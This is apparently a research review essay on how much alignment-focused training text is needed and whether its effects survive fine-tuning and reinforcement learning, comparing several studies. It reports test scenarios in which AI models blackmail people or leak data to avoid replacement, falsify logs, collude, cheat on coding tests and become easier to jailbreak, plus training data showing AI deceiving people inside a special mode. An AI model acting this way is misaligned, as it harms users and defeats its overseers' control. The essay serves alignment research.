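Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. In discussing their filtered models, they cite work in which some exposure to toxic text helped models learn what to avoid, and the same could be true here. This model's misalignment rate also fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of the second training stage, although misaligned documents made up the same share of the data as before. That stage introduced the multiple-choice questions, so the model may have been learning the test format. The result could also be due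 to chance, because each version is a single training run and the published error bars cover only the variation between prompts.

On the personality test, base models trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model, but most of this effect disappeared after post-training. In the same family of models, about 60% of the effect on the misalignment questions survived post-training, so a retention rate measured on one test can't be applied to another.

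The team also tested whether the assistants would drift back towards their base-model behaviour. After training on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python tasks, their misalignment rates stayed close to where post-training had left them. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all four main models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained with aligned documents throughout. The rates measured after post-training were therefore a good guide to behaviour after harmless further training, but not after harmful fine-tuning. Similarly, in Dispatch, a few conflicting examples overrode the Charter documents.

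All of these results come from short scenarios with two options. OpenAI tested similar documents and found no meaningful gain in chat and agent tasks, so a budget from this table may not apply to them.

### Late documents and the elevenfold budget

Suppose a team requires aligned documents to cut misaligned choices by 20 points compared with the unfiltered model. In the base models, 500 million tokens cut them by 39 points when added in the second stage and by 44 in continued pretraining. In the assistants with no system prompt, the same continued pretraining cuts them by only 19.7 points, while 5.5 billion tokens throughout training cut them by 21.7. The smallest tested dose that meets the target is therefore eleven times as large for these assistants as for the base models.

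That elevenfold increase depends on the two-point gap between 15.2% and 13.2%. The standard errors are 0.7 and 1.5 points, and a second training run could easily differ by more than that gap. When the assistants are told to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates are practically tied at 9.4% and 9.3%, and 500 million tokens are again enough to pass the threshold.

Tice and colleagues also repeated the comparison in models whose general training data had been filtered for AI-related text. In these models, continued pretraining did better than documents throughout when the assistants had no system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%), but worse with each of the other three prompts. The order of the two approaches after post-training is too unstable to choose between them. The change in the gap is more convincing, because late documents led by 8 points in the base models and that lead disappeared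 in nearly all versions of the assistant test.

These models differ in more than dose. The second-stage and continued-pretraining versions both had 500 million document tokens from the same mix, but these were spread over 50 billion tokens of training in the second stage and only one billion in continued pretraining. Continued pretraining also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, back to where the second stage had started. The two base models with aligned documents differed by only 5 points, but after post-training the gap was 9 points with no system prompt. "500 million tokens" therefore doesn't fully describe either training run.

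The unfiltered model is also an imperfect control for continued pretraining, because it didn't get the extra billion tokens. Comparing aligned with misaligned documents at the same placement avoids this problem:

| Placement | Gap between aligned and misaligned documents, base models | Same gap, assistants with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 41.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Second stage only | 61.2 points | 20.4 points |
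| Continued pretraining | 72.6 points | 30.5 points |

Post-training removed about two-thirds of the gap in the first two rows and somewhat less in the third. Late documents still ranked first on this measure. The value in the "throughout" row is so low partly because misaligned documents with that placement ended up helping.

The published rates also allow a rough check of the condition for an unchanged ranking. The unfiltered model and the four models with late documents kept the same order after post-training. From least to most misaligned, the base models' rates were 0.9%, 6.0%, 44.7%, 67.2% and 73.5%, and the corresponding assistants' rates were 15.2%, 24.2%, 34.9%, 44.6% and 45.7%. The order is the same under all four system prompts and on both sets of questions. It changes when the models with documents throughout are included. The aligned one had a higher rate than the other two aligned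 models before post-training and a lower rate than both afterward, and the misaligned one dropped below the unfiltered model.

This suggests that a base-model test can help compare document sets added at the same point in training, but it can't show whether to add them early or late. Five models are weak evidence for this, and most of the gaps between them were already large at the start. In the filtered versions, the two models with late aligned documents started only half a point apart, and their order then reversed. None of these comparisons varies the dose while keeping placement fixed, as a dose-response curve requires.

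The budget for the base models may be well below 500 million tokens. Tice and colleagues found that base models usually reached their final misalignment rate fairly early in the second stage. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 8.4 billion tokens, with about 84 million document tokens in each interval. Tracking the misalignment rate of assistants in the same way would require post-training each checkpoint separately.

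### When more fine-tuning removes the difference

The difference between the two readings has already affected how other researchers describe the result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* explains that its approach may give a lower bound on effectiveness, because Tice and colleagues had found late placement "somewhat less effective". That is true of the assistants with no system prompt (15.2% against 13.2%). But the remark doesn't mention an endpoint, so readers could wrongly apply it to the base models, where late placement was much more effective (0.9% against 9.2%).

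The animal study's own results depend even more on when the researchers measured. They used Llama 3.1 8B and wrote documents associating helpful, honest and harmless AI with compassion for animals. In the main comparison, they trained one model on about 2,500 of these documents and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gives compassionate advice. Both models then received ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to animals.

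The test has 26 open-ended questions on topics such as farming, wildlife and urban planning. Another language model grades each reply pass or fail on up to 13 points, including whether the reply mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't raise it. The score is the average over those points. The researchers ran the test 30 times.

| Unrelated fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs | Difference |
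|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

With a threshold of 5 points, the documents are enough at the first two readings but not at the third. The first two differences are large or statistically significant, and the third is not significant. Doubling the fine-tuning changed whether the documents were enough, so "after fine-tuning" is too vague to define an endpoint.

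The last column, however, measures the documents' advantage over pairs that were also meant to teach compassion, not over an untreated control. The gap closed between 2,500 and 5,000 examples because the model trained on pairs gained 10 points, while the one trained on documents gained about 4. The researchers suspect this happened because their pairs were structured differently from the later fine-tuning data. The early fall from 76.8% to 47.9% indicates that much of the documents' effect was fragile, but some of it may have remained despite the final tie.

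The document model also trained on more relevant tokens than the question-and-answer model, 5.12 million versus 0.19 million, because only the replies counted in the question-and-answer training. Comparing token budgets for the two formats would require testing several token counts for each.

A better-matched control in the same study was trained on documents about urban density, produced by the same process. The animal-welfare model scored 11 points higher than this control on the animal test. It also showed more compassion towards people, whom its documents never mentioned, and this advantage remained statistically significant after further fine-tuning. The evidence of a lasting effect is clearer for people than for animals, although there was less reason to expect an effect on people.

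Fine-tuning can also raise scores without teaching any compassion. A base model that had not been trained on any animal documents rose from 10.2% to 17–20% after generic supervised fine-tuning, probably because it became better at answering questions. A team that compared a fine-tuned model trained on the documents with a base model that wasn't would wrongly attribute that gain to the documents.

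The researchers note that their result conflicts with the persistence found by Tice and colleagues, and suggest that the order of training may be responsible. Tice and colleagues started from base models, whereas the animal study's main comparison started from a model that was already an assistant. Another of the study's experiments weakens this explanation. The paper describes it as starting from the base version of Llama, yet supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not.

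Several other differences could matter. Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as many document tokens and updated all the weights, while the animal study trained small add-on matrices and kept the original weights fixed. One test uses a choice between two options, and the other has a judge mark open replies, where a change in style can raise or lower the score. The amount of post-training can't explain the conflict by itself, since the effect persisted through 2.1 million conversations in one study and mostly faded after a few thousand examples in the other.

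### Effects that need fine-tuning to appear

Testing before fine-tuning can also underestimate the documents' effect. Li and colleagues designed Model Spec midtraining for a case where this is likely. They assume that example conversations don't make their purpose clear. In the cream-cheese experiment described earlier, the replies alone don't show which broader value, if any, the model should learn, and the documents are meant to clarify this.

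Four scores are enough to describe this. Let Y(0, 0) be the score with neither documents nor fine-tuning, Y(1, 0) with documents only, Y(0, 1) with fine-tuning only, and Y(1, 1) with both. Then:

- effect of the documents before fine-tuning = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- effect of the documents after fine-tuning = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

If the documents only influence how the model generalises from the fine-tuning examples, their effect before fine-tuning is zero at every dose. A likelihood probe or sampling test at that stage could not yield a token budget, however good the documents were. For the cheese experiment, Baines and colleagues estimated a stricter quantity, the difference between the effects before and after fine-tuning.

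After identical cheese fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 8B model trained on affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions. The documents had some effect even without the cheese conversations. Models that had only the documents and general instruction training showed the intended values less strongly, so measuring them would have underestimated the effect.

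The stronger evidence comes from a test in which a model acts as a company's email agent. The model learns from its messages that it may be replaced, and it has a chance to prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The documents discuss self-preservation and why good ends can't justify such actions. The fine-tuning examples are single-turn conversations without any of these tools or circumstances.

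| Model | Before the intervention | Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages are rates of harmful action. Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. For Qwen2.5, the combination lowered the rate 43 points further than fine-tuning with written reasoning did. For Qwen3, that fine-tuning left a rate of only 14%, so no dose of documents could have met a threshold of a further 20-point reduction.

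The test with 41 million document tokens varied the number of fine-tuning examples, so it shows roughly how much fine-tuning data the documents can replace. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data for comparable performance. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth when the examples had no written reasoning and a tenth when they did. These experiments don't show how the effect changes with the number of document tokens.

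With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions, with or without the documents. Someone who measured only at that point would conclude that the 41 million tokens of documents had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that a harder test might still show a difference between the models. The scaling results also come from one training run per setting, while the percentages in the table are averages of four.

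Li and colleagues found that the content of a specification matters even when the number of tokens is fixed. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one broke them into more detailed subrules. Both longer specifications lowered the rate of harmful actions. Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases after training on the rules alone, 12% with the subrules, and 2% with the explanations. If a team set a threshold for such misuse, a model trained on the same number of tokens could pass with one specification and fail with another.

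Baines and colleagues treat the fine-tuning in this method as a special case of elicitation fine-tuning. A developer who skips this step might reject documents that would have worked. But including it makes the budget specific to the examples used, so a developer who plans to use other examples would have to measure again.

### Forgetting the documents is a different matter

Effects might shrink because post-training makes the model forget the documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured such forgetting directly in OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's probabilities reveal that it was trained on a given document. They repeated the institute's 50-billion-token second stage for the 1-billion-parameter model and inserted 7,814 documents, mostly research papers,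 encyclopedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. The control was the institute's own run, which used otherwise the same data.

The researchers had arranged the documents in closely matched pairs and chosen which of each pair to insert by the toss of a coin. Their measure is

effect = [L(inserted) − L_control(inserted)] − [L(partner) − L_control(partner)],

where L is the average log-probability per token in the treated model and L_control is the same quantity in the control. Subtracting the partner removes any general gain from training on similar text.

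For documents the model had seen once, the average effect was 0.0221, or about 2.2% higher probability per token. The researchers then gave both models the full official post-training.

| Stage | Average effect per token | Share of the original | Effect divided by its spread across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.71 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.65 |
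| After preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning left the share nearly unchanged at 89%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect, and preference optimisation partly restored it. This pattern would be expected if supervised fine-tuning makes models more alike and preference optimisation doesn't, but the study didn't test that explanation.

The average makes the trace look more stable than it was. The values in the last column of the table fell at each stage, which means the effect became harder to distinguish from the variation between pairs. The individual effects before post-training correlated at only 0.34 with those after preference optimisation, so many documents with a strong trace at the start no longer had one at the end.

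This measures memory for text, not a disposition. But if a trace of 90% is typical, wholesale forgetting does not explain well why an effect on behaviour shrinks by half or changes sign. Banaei and colleagues studied one small model and ordinary documents, so the comparison with synthetic documents about AI is only suggestive.

Their inserted documents also show how likelihood probes can mislead. Training on research papers made the treated model assign a higher probability, by 0.0421 per token, to other research papers that neither it nor its control had trained on. The extra gain for a paper it had seen was only 0.0232. Without matched text, a probe comparing the treated model with its control would have measured mostly general familiarity with research papers. The neutral-text control for the bookkeeping documents is meant to solve this problem.

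Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept 21% of their highest measured effect by the end of the stage, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%. A single measurement at the end would have missed this difference, because early and late documents finished with similar effects. They did so because the learning rate was higher at the start and the early documents had a larger initial effect. This balance depends on how the learning rate falls, which is another reason to be careful with general claims about early and late placement.

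When the study varied the number of copies, the effect on research papers grew almost exactly in proportion, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. If supervised fine-tuning removed 30% of the effect at every number of copies, reaching a fixed threshold would take about 43% more copies (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). For the bookkeeping model, whose log-odds grow only with the logarithm of the dose, the same loss raised the budget nearly sevenfold. Converting one budget into another therefore requires knowing the shape of the dose-response curve as well as the share of the effect that survives post-training.

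## How reinforcement learning and unfamiliar tests change the estimate

Most of the assistants in the last section had only supervised and preference training. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, and they care about situations that no training document described. Studies that include reinforcement learning also tend to use tests further from the documents, so when an effect disappears, either change could be responsible. If the documents taught a habit that did not generalize to the new situations, the developer needs broader documents. If later training overrode a general habit, more documents of any kind may not help much, and the developer should look at the later training.

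### Why reinforcement learning could act differently

Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on replies the model would rarely give, but reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. For a choice between two replies, let p be the probability of the one that earns more and r the difference in reward. The average push on the log-odds is then

r × p × (1 − p).

This is 0.25r when p is 50% and about 0.01r when p is 1%. Training barely reinforces a behaviour that the model hardly ever shows, even if the behaviour would earn a high reward.

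Suppose a bookkeeping assistant reports nearly every error, but its reward favours tidy summaries, which are easier to write if it hides errors. At the start, the control hides errors 1% of the time and the model treated with the documents does so 0.1% of the time. Under this formula, the treated model needs about nine times as many training steps to reach 50%. Many methods rescale the rewards within each group of replies, which would cut the ratio to about three. Either way, the documents would seem to give almost complete protection if the test came after the control had changed but before the treated model had, and none if it came much later. The budget therefore depends on when the reinforcement learning stops.

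### A design that separates the two causes

A clean experiment would train models on several doses of the same documents, then put each model and its control through two kinds of post-training built from the same prompts. It would give every model a near test and a far test in the same format. If the near test used multiple choice and the far test used long tasks with tools, the change in format could also explain differences in the results.

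It also needs a measurement before post-training, and the invented numbers below show why. They give the effect of the bookkeeping documents, in points, measured on ledgers like those in the documents and on hospital drug charts.

| Test and stage | The habit never reached drug charts | Reinforcement learning overrode the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, before post-training | 30 | 30 |
| Ledger, after supervised fine-tuning | 26 | 26 |
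| Ledger, after reinforcement learning | 24 | 6 |
| Drug chart, before post-training | 2 | 25 |
| Drug chart, after supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 21 |
| Drug chart, after reinforcement learning | 1 | 4 |

A team that measured only the last row would find a negligible effect in both cases.

No published experiment on documents like these covers every combination in the table. Dispatch, by Baines and colleagues, kept the test fixed and changed the training. In its headline figures, the documents' advantage fell from 34 points after supervised fine-tuning to 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The rates given earlier imply an advantage nearer 20 points after supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

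### OpenAI's test at three distances

OpenAI's experiment instead kept the post-training fixed and varied the test. Its researchers wanted to know whether Tice and colleagues' results would hold in something close to a commercial training process. They started with an ordinarily pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They used no replay data.

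All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The three models performed about equally well on tests of science and programming. Every alignment test prompted the model to reason before answering or acting.

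| Test | Aligned against misaligned documents | Comparison with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to write the documents | Clear gap in the expected order | The untreated model came in between |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Smaller gap | The untreated model came in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five; each kind of document did better on one of the others | Both treated models scored the same or better |
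| Agentic tests, averaged | No significant difference | No significant difference |

One of the chat tests checked replies against OpenAI's written rules for its models. In another, the model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, and a second model inspected its reasoning for deceit. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a set of difficult dilemmas about human well-being.

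Both treated models clearly beat the untreated one on those two tests. A team that compared only misaligned documents with no documents would conclude that 340 million tokens about misbehaving AI improve a model's conduct. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document make AI alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaves. The untreated model also received no other text in place of the documents, so comparing the two treated models is again fairer. That comparison shows an effect near zero on most chat tests.

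The agentic tests included scenarios where a model could secretly break rules, and coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents scored best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one about verifying long documents. With only one model of each kind, these mixed results could easily be due to chance.

The gap on the multiple-choice questions was still there at the end of reasoning post-training, so this post is better evidence about distance than about reinforcement learning. Later papers have tended to cite it as evidence about reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues, for example, summarise it as finding that the effects tend to disappear through reasoning post-training, and the post's own introduction uses similar words. The remaining gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found, but all the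 scores were much higher, which left less room for a difference. The two experiments also used different models and different post-training, so reinforcement learning may have had little to do with the smaller gap.

During reinforcement learning, multiple-choice scores stayed level or fell slightly for the models trained with aligned documents or none. The model trained with misaligned documents improved and then got worse again, so the gap was probably narrowest partway through. Although the training contained no safety examples, it improved alignment on every chat test except blackmail, and in the far tests this change was larger than any effect of the documents.

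### What a single dose can establish

The OpenAI researchers cautioned that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is reasonable, since Tice and colleagues added 500 million late in training, but comparing one treated model with one control can't show how the effect depends on the number of tokens.

On the near questions, if the gap exceeds the chosen threshold, the budget is at most 340 million tokens. It could be 5 million. On the chat and agentic tests there are three possibilities:

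- The curve rises later, and the budget is above 340 million.
- The curve is flat, and no dose is enough.
- The curve rose at a smaller dose and has already come back down.

The last of these may sound contrived, but a sweep of doses published six months later has this shape.

### The same doses after two kinds of post-training

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to teach a model to keep bad behaviour inside a designated context. They added a token to the model's vocabulary to name a "quarantine" mode. Their documents show AI systems giving dangerous advice, deceiving people or helping criminals in this mode, with comments explaining that the same systems behave well outside it. They hoped that if a developer later trained the model on flawed data while the system prompt placed it in this mode, the bad behaviour wouldn't spread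 to ordinary use.

The disposition is therefore to behave well when outside the mode after learning to behave badly inside it. This can't be measured until the model has had some training in bad behavior, so it has no token budget before post-training.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of replay data. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the mode named in the system prompt. They then tested it without naming the mode, on new requests for advice and on six broader tests of misalignment.

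They also trained nine models on doses from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. At 10 million, the documents had little effect. From 100 million upwards, every model did clearly better than one trained without the documents. The rates were lowest at 300 million and rose at higher doses.

| Model | Risky advice after supervised fine-tuning | Broader misalignment after supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
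|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 49% | 41% | Near the maximum on both |
| 300 million tokens, main corpus | 21% | 17% | Near zero in every run |
| 300 million tokens, corpus from the sweep | 26% | 19% | Far less protection |
| 1.8 billion tokens | 38% | 26% | Not part of the sweep |

If the threshold is a 20-point reduction, 300 million tokens are enough to reach it on both kinds of test, but 1.8 billion are not enough on either. A team that tried only the larger amount would report that the documents had failed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that models learn the described behaviour more readily than the condition attached to it, so a very large corpus mostly teaches the bad behaviour.

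For reinforcement learning, the researchers started again from the models trained on 10 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion tokens. Each model answered requests for advice under a prompt that named the mode, and a judge gave higher rewards to more dangerous answers. The researchers then tested each model under an ordinary prompt. The results depended more strongly on corpus size than they had after supervised fine-tuning. Repeated runs also differed widely at every size, so the researchers plotted each run separately, and the plots don't give a single token budget.

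The two 300-million-token corpora are the clearest evidence that similar results after supervised fine-tuning can diverge after reinforcement learning. Both corpora came from the same generation procedure and covered the same three kinds of misbehaviour in equal parts, but the second was a fresh sample from a larger pool. After supervised fine-tuning, the resulting models differed by 5 points on risky advice and 2 on the broader tests, which gave almost no reason to prefer the first corpus. After reinforcement learning, the first stayed near zero in every run, while the second was far less effective.

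O'Brien and colleagues conclude that corpus size doesn't determine whether a boundary survives reinforcement learning, and that luck plays a part. Because there are only two corpora to compare, the luck could come from which documents each one happened to include or from the training run itself. Either way, a token budget would also need a threshold for the share of models that keep the boundary, and there may be no number of tokens at which most of them do.

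Control documents also looked better after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Three control corpora used the new token without teaching the model to confine harmful behaviour to it. In one, the AI relates everything to baking when it is in the mode. In another, its topic is the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the third, the mode changes nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, these corpora lowered risky advice by an average of 9 points and broader misalignment by 13. After reinforcement learning on dangerous advice, misalignment still often spread outside the mode. With a 10-point threshold on the broader tests, the controls would on average pass after supervised fine-tuning, although they contain nothing about safety.

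### Is it the method or the amount of pressure?

The comparison by O'Brien and colleagues keeps the test nearly the same, so the test's distance from the documents can't explain the change. But the two kinds of post-training differed in more than method. The supervised stage made one pass through 18,447 conversations, while the reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 steps of 64 replies each, or 128,000 replies. Reinforcement learning also pushed the untreated model to near-total misalignment, compared with 49% on risky advice after supervised fine-tuning. The boundary may therefore hold under moderate training pressure and fail under stronger pressure, regardless of the method.

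One check would be to stop the reinforcement learning when the untreated model gives risky advice 49% of the time, and compare the treated models at that point. If results for the two corpora still differed widely, the method would be the more likely cause.

The runs fit the earlier calculation about rare behaviour fairly well. Misalignment started rising at points several hundred steps apart in different runs of the same model, and in some it never rose much before training ended. O'Brien and colleagues warn that an average over such runs mixes models at different points in the same transition. A low final rate can also mean that reinforcement learning hadn't yet taught the model to behave badly. Testing the model inside the mode as well can tell these cases apart. If it gives dangerous advice there and safe advice elsewhere, the boundary is working.

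Their experiments also show that the result depends on how closely a test resembles the fine-tuning, as well as on its distance from the documents. The model with the main corpus gave risky advice 21% of the time under an ordinary prompt. The rate was 38% when the prompt said it was in "sandbox mode", 43% in "simulation mode", and 51% in "quarantine mode", written as an ordinary English word. Before the risky-advice training, the rate was 0% under all four prompts. The extra words made the test resemble the fine-tuning, whose prompts also announced a special mode. A token budget measured under the ordinary prompt doesn't cover prompts with such wording.

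Something similar happened when the reinforcement learning rewarded both dangerous advice and obedience to formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The formatting instructions became a cue for the bad behaviour, so adding them to the test questions made the treated models more misaligned, even without the mode.

### What survives further training depends on the test

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) measured two outcomes after the same further training and got different results. They trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens. They inserted short first-person comments, totaling about 2.7 billion tokens, into about a tenth of the documents. The comments were written to reflect a set of principles for the assistant. Some models saw them throughout pretraining, some only in a final stage, some in both,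 and some never. Only the version with comments just in the final stage resembles continued pretraining. All the models then received supervised fine-tuning on conversations in the same voice as the comments.

The researchers tested the models' values with multiple-choice questions about the principles and with moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should hide fabricated drug trial results to keep the drug available. In both tests, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options. They sampled replies to test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

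They then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Value scores fell in every model, but the models that had seen the comments from the start still scored higher than the others. All the models became much easier to jailbreak. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data kept the rate at about 2% and largely preserved the value scores.

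A team asking whether early comments have an effect that lasts through chemistry training could therefore conclude from the dilemmas that they do and from the jailbreaks that they don't. The researchers interpret this as evidence that values lie deeper in the model than refusals do. That may be right, but the tests also measure different things. The dilemma test is scored from probabilities, while the usual jailbreak score counts an attack as successful if any of five sampled replies complies. If the replies are independent and every request is equally risky, success rates of 2%, 20% and 60% mean that about 0.4%, 4% and 17% of individual replies are harmful. The scoring rule therefore makes the collapse in refusals look larger. The chemistry training had also damaged the models' ability to answer with a single letter, so the researchers changed the dilemma test afterwards to supply the beginning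 of the answer.

The same split appears before the chemistry training. The researchers trained the early and late versions on exactly the same tokens. Late comments made the models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as early ones did, but they hardly improved scores on the principles and didn't improve choices in the dilemmas. Whether 2.7 billion tokens placed late are enough can therefore depend on the endpoint.

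### Was the disposition never general?

The results with late comments favour the explanation that some documents never produce a general disposition. Models given late comments did not improve on unfamiliar dilemmas, even though they had received no reinforcement learning and their supervised fine-tuning matched the comments in style and values. Early comments did produce an improvement, so the test could detect one. The advantage of early over late comments was 19 points in the 3-billion-parameter models and about 4 points in smaller models trained on less text, so a small pilot could easily miss it.

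Dispatch gives weaker support, through results on the two Charter clauses that the fine-tuning never exercised. When every fine-tuning example followed the Charter, 190 million tokens of documents raised the success rate on those clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma had fully learned the demonstrated clauses, and nothing in its fine-tuning contradicted the other two, but the habit it learned didn't extend far beyond the clauses it was shown.

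Two training sets that produce equal scores on a familiar test can differ in how far their effects reach, as Anthropic's work on its Claude models shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 85 million tokens of conversations built to resemble the test, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means and declined. The rate of misconduct on the test fell to about 1%. They got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The model trained on the smaller set misbehaved less on a broader automated assessment. Both sets were supervised conversations, but the lesson also applies to training on documents.

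Other results fit the idea that later training overrode a disposition. In Dispatch, the documents' advantage shrank when only the fine-tuning method changed. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason before choosing a crew, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It hadn't lost the text, but they couldn't tell whether it was forgetting some of the rules or ignoring them. Results from the two 300-million-token corpora also support this explanation, since both models behaved with restraint on the broader tests until reinforcement learning made their behaviour diverge.

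For OpenAI's chat and agentic tests, the first explanation seems better because the effect on near questions survived the same reinforcement learning, though this isn't certain. Suppose the documents had produced effects of 30 points on the near questions and 5 on the far ones, and later training removed 60% of each. That would leave 12 points and 2 points, and a modest experiment would detect only the 12-point effect. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the aligned and misaligned models on the far tests before reinforcement learning began, ideally at more than one dose.

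However, the effect sometimes persists on unfamiliar tests and after reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems, none of them written to resemble the tests. In a test where the model acts on its own, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, and the models that started better aligned kept their lead on all three measures tracked.

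This differs from OpenAI's experiment in the documents, models and tests, so the result can't be attributed to the reward alone. The reward is plausibly part of the explanation, because rewarding harmless behaviour reinforces what the documents teach, while rewarding correct mathematics neither reinforces nor opposes it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour improved results on more than 80% of over 50 alignment tests outside the training data, compared with a baseline that used the same amount of computing. Even training only on health questions reduced deception elsewhere, so reinforcement learning can evidently spread a disposition as well as weaken one.

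*MidTool* (2026) found that models trained on documents about using tools learned faster during reinforcement learning than models without that training. The other models narrowed the gap in reward as training continued, but the first group kept its advantage on tests outside the training environment. So even when two models earn the same reward, the documents may have made a difference that the reward doesn't measure. This result concerns an ability, and a disposition may behave differently.

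## Which endpoint a safety-relevant budget should rest on

The budget for one set of documents can be many times larger for one endpoint than for another, so anyone who needs a single number has to choose an endpoint first. The right choice depends on how they will use the number.

### Three decisions

In the first invented bookkeeping example, the effect reached 0.20 at 20 million tokens on the likelihood probe and at 80 million on the finished assistant's replies. A developer who wants an assistant that reports errors, and who trusts the probe, would stop at 20 million tokens. The assistant would report errors only 6 percentage points more often, not 20. Too small a budget is the more harmful mistake here, because the developer may drop other checks, believing that the assistant now catches errors.

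Now suppose the documents describe bookkeepers who hide errors, and the numbers stay the same. The developer has to decide how much of this text can remain in the training data, so the harmful mistake is now a budget that is too large. A limit just under 80 million tokens, based on the replies, would allow 20 million tokens, which is enough to make the assistant hide errors 6 points more often.

At first, a researcher with twenty candidate corpora only needs to rank them correctly, which doesn't require a token budget. Keeping a poor corpus wastes one round of post-training. Rejecting the best one is worse, because nobody is likely to test it again. The measure used for ranking can be wrong about the size of every effect as long as the best corpus is among those that go on to post-training.

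| Decision | What the person needs | Costly mistake | Suitable endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on a beneficial change | A dose whose effect lasts in the deployed model | Budget too small | What the finished model does in realistic situations |
| Limit harmful text | The smallest dose that could matter | Budget too large | The most sensitive measure with a known link to harm |
| Screen many corpora | Their correct order | Rejecting the best corpus | A cheap measure that ranks them as the finished models would |

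### The case for testing the finished model

For a developer who relies on a beneficial change, the argument for measuring behaviour after post-training has three premises:

1. Harm comes from what a model does, including what it writes to people.
2. People meet the model after post-training.
3. Earlier measurements don't reliably predict what the post-trained model will do.

The premise about acts is well supported. In Dispatch, two models with nearly the same quiz scores made very different choices. Baines and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but looked ordinary in chat tests. But the premise doesn't rule out using probabilities. If a harmful reply has a probability of 0.01%, a million such conversations will contain about 100 harmful replies, so the probability is the rate of the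 act. When a model's job is to give advice, endorsing a bad rule is also an act.

That people meet the post-trained model is true of most commercial assistants, but not of base models that anyone can download.

The claim about prediction is the least secure of the three because it rests on few experiments. In the study by Tice and colleagues, post-training reversed the effect of one set of documents but preserved the ranking of the models that received documents late. Early measurements therefore sometimes predict how the finished model will behave, but nobody can yet tell in advance when they will. Until an early measurement has been well validated, this is a good reason to test the finished model.

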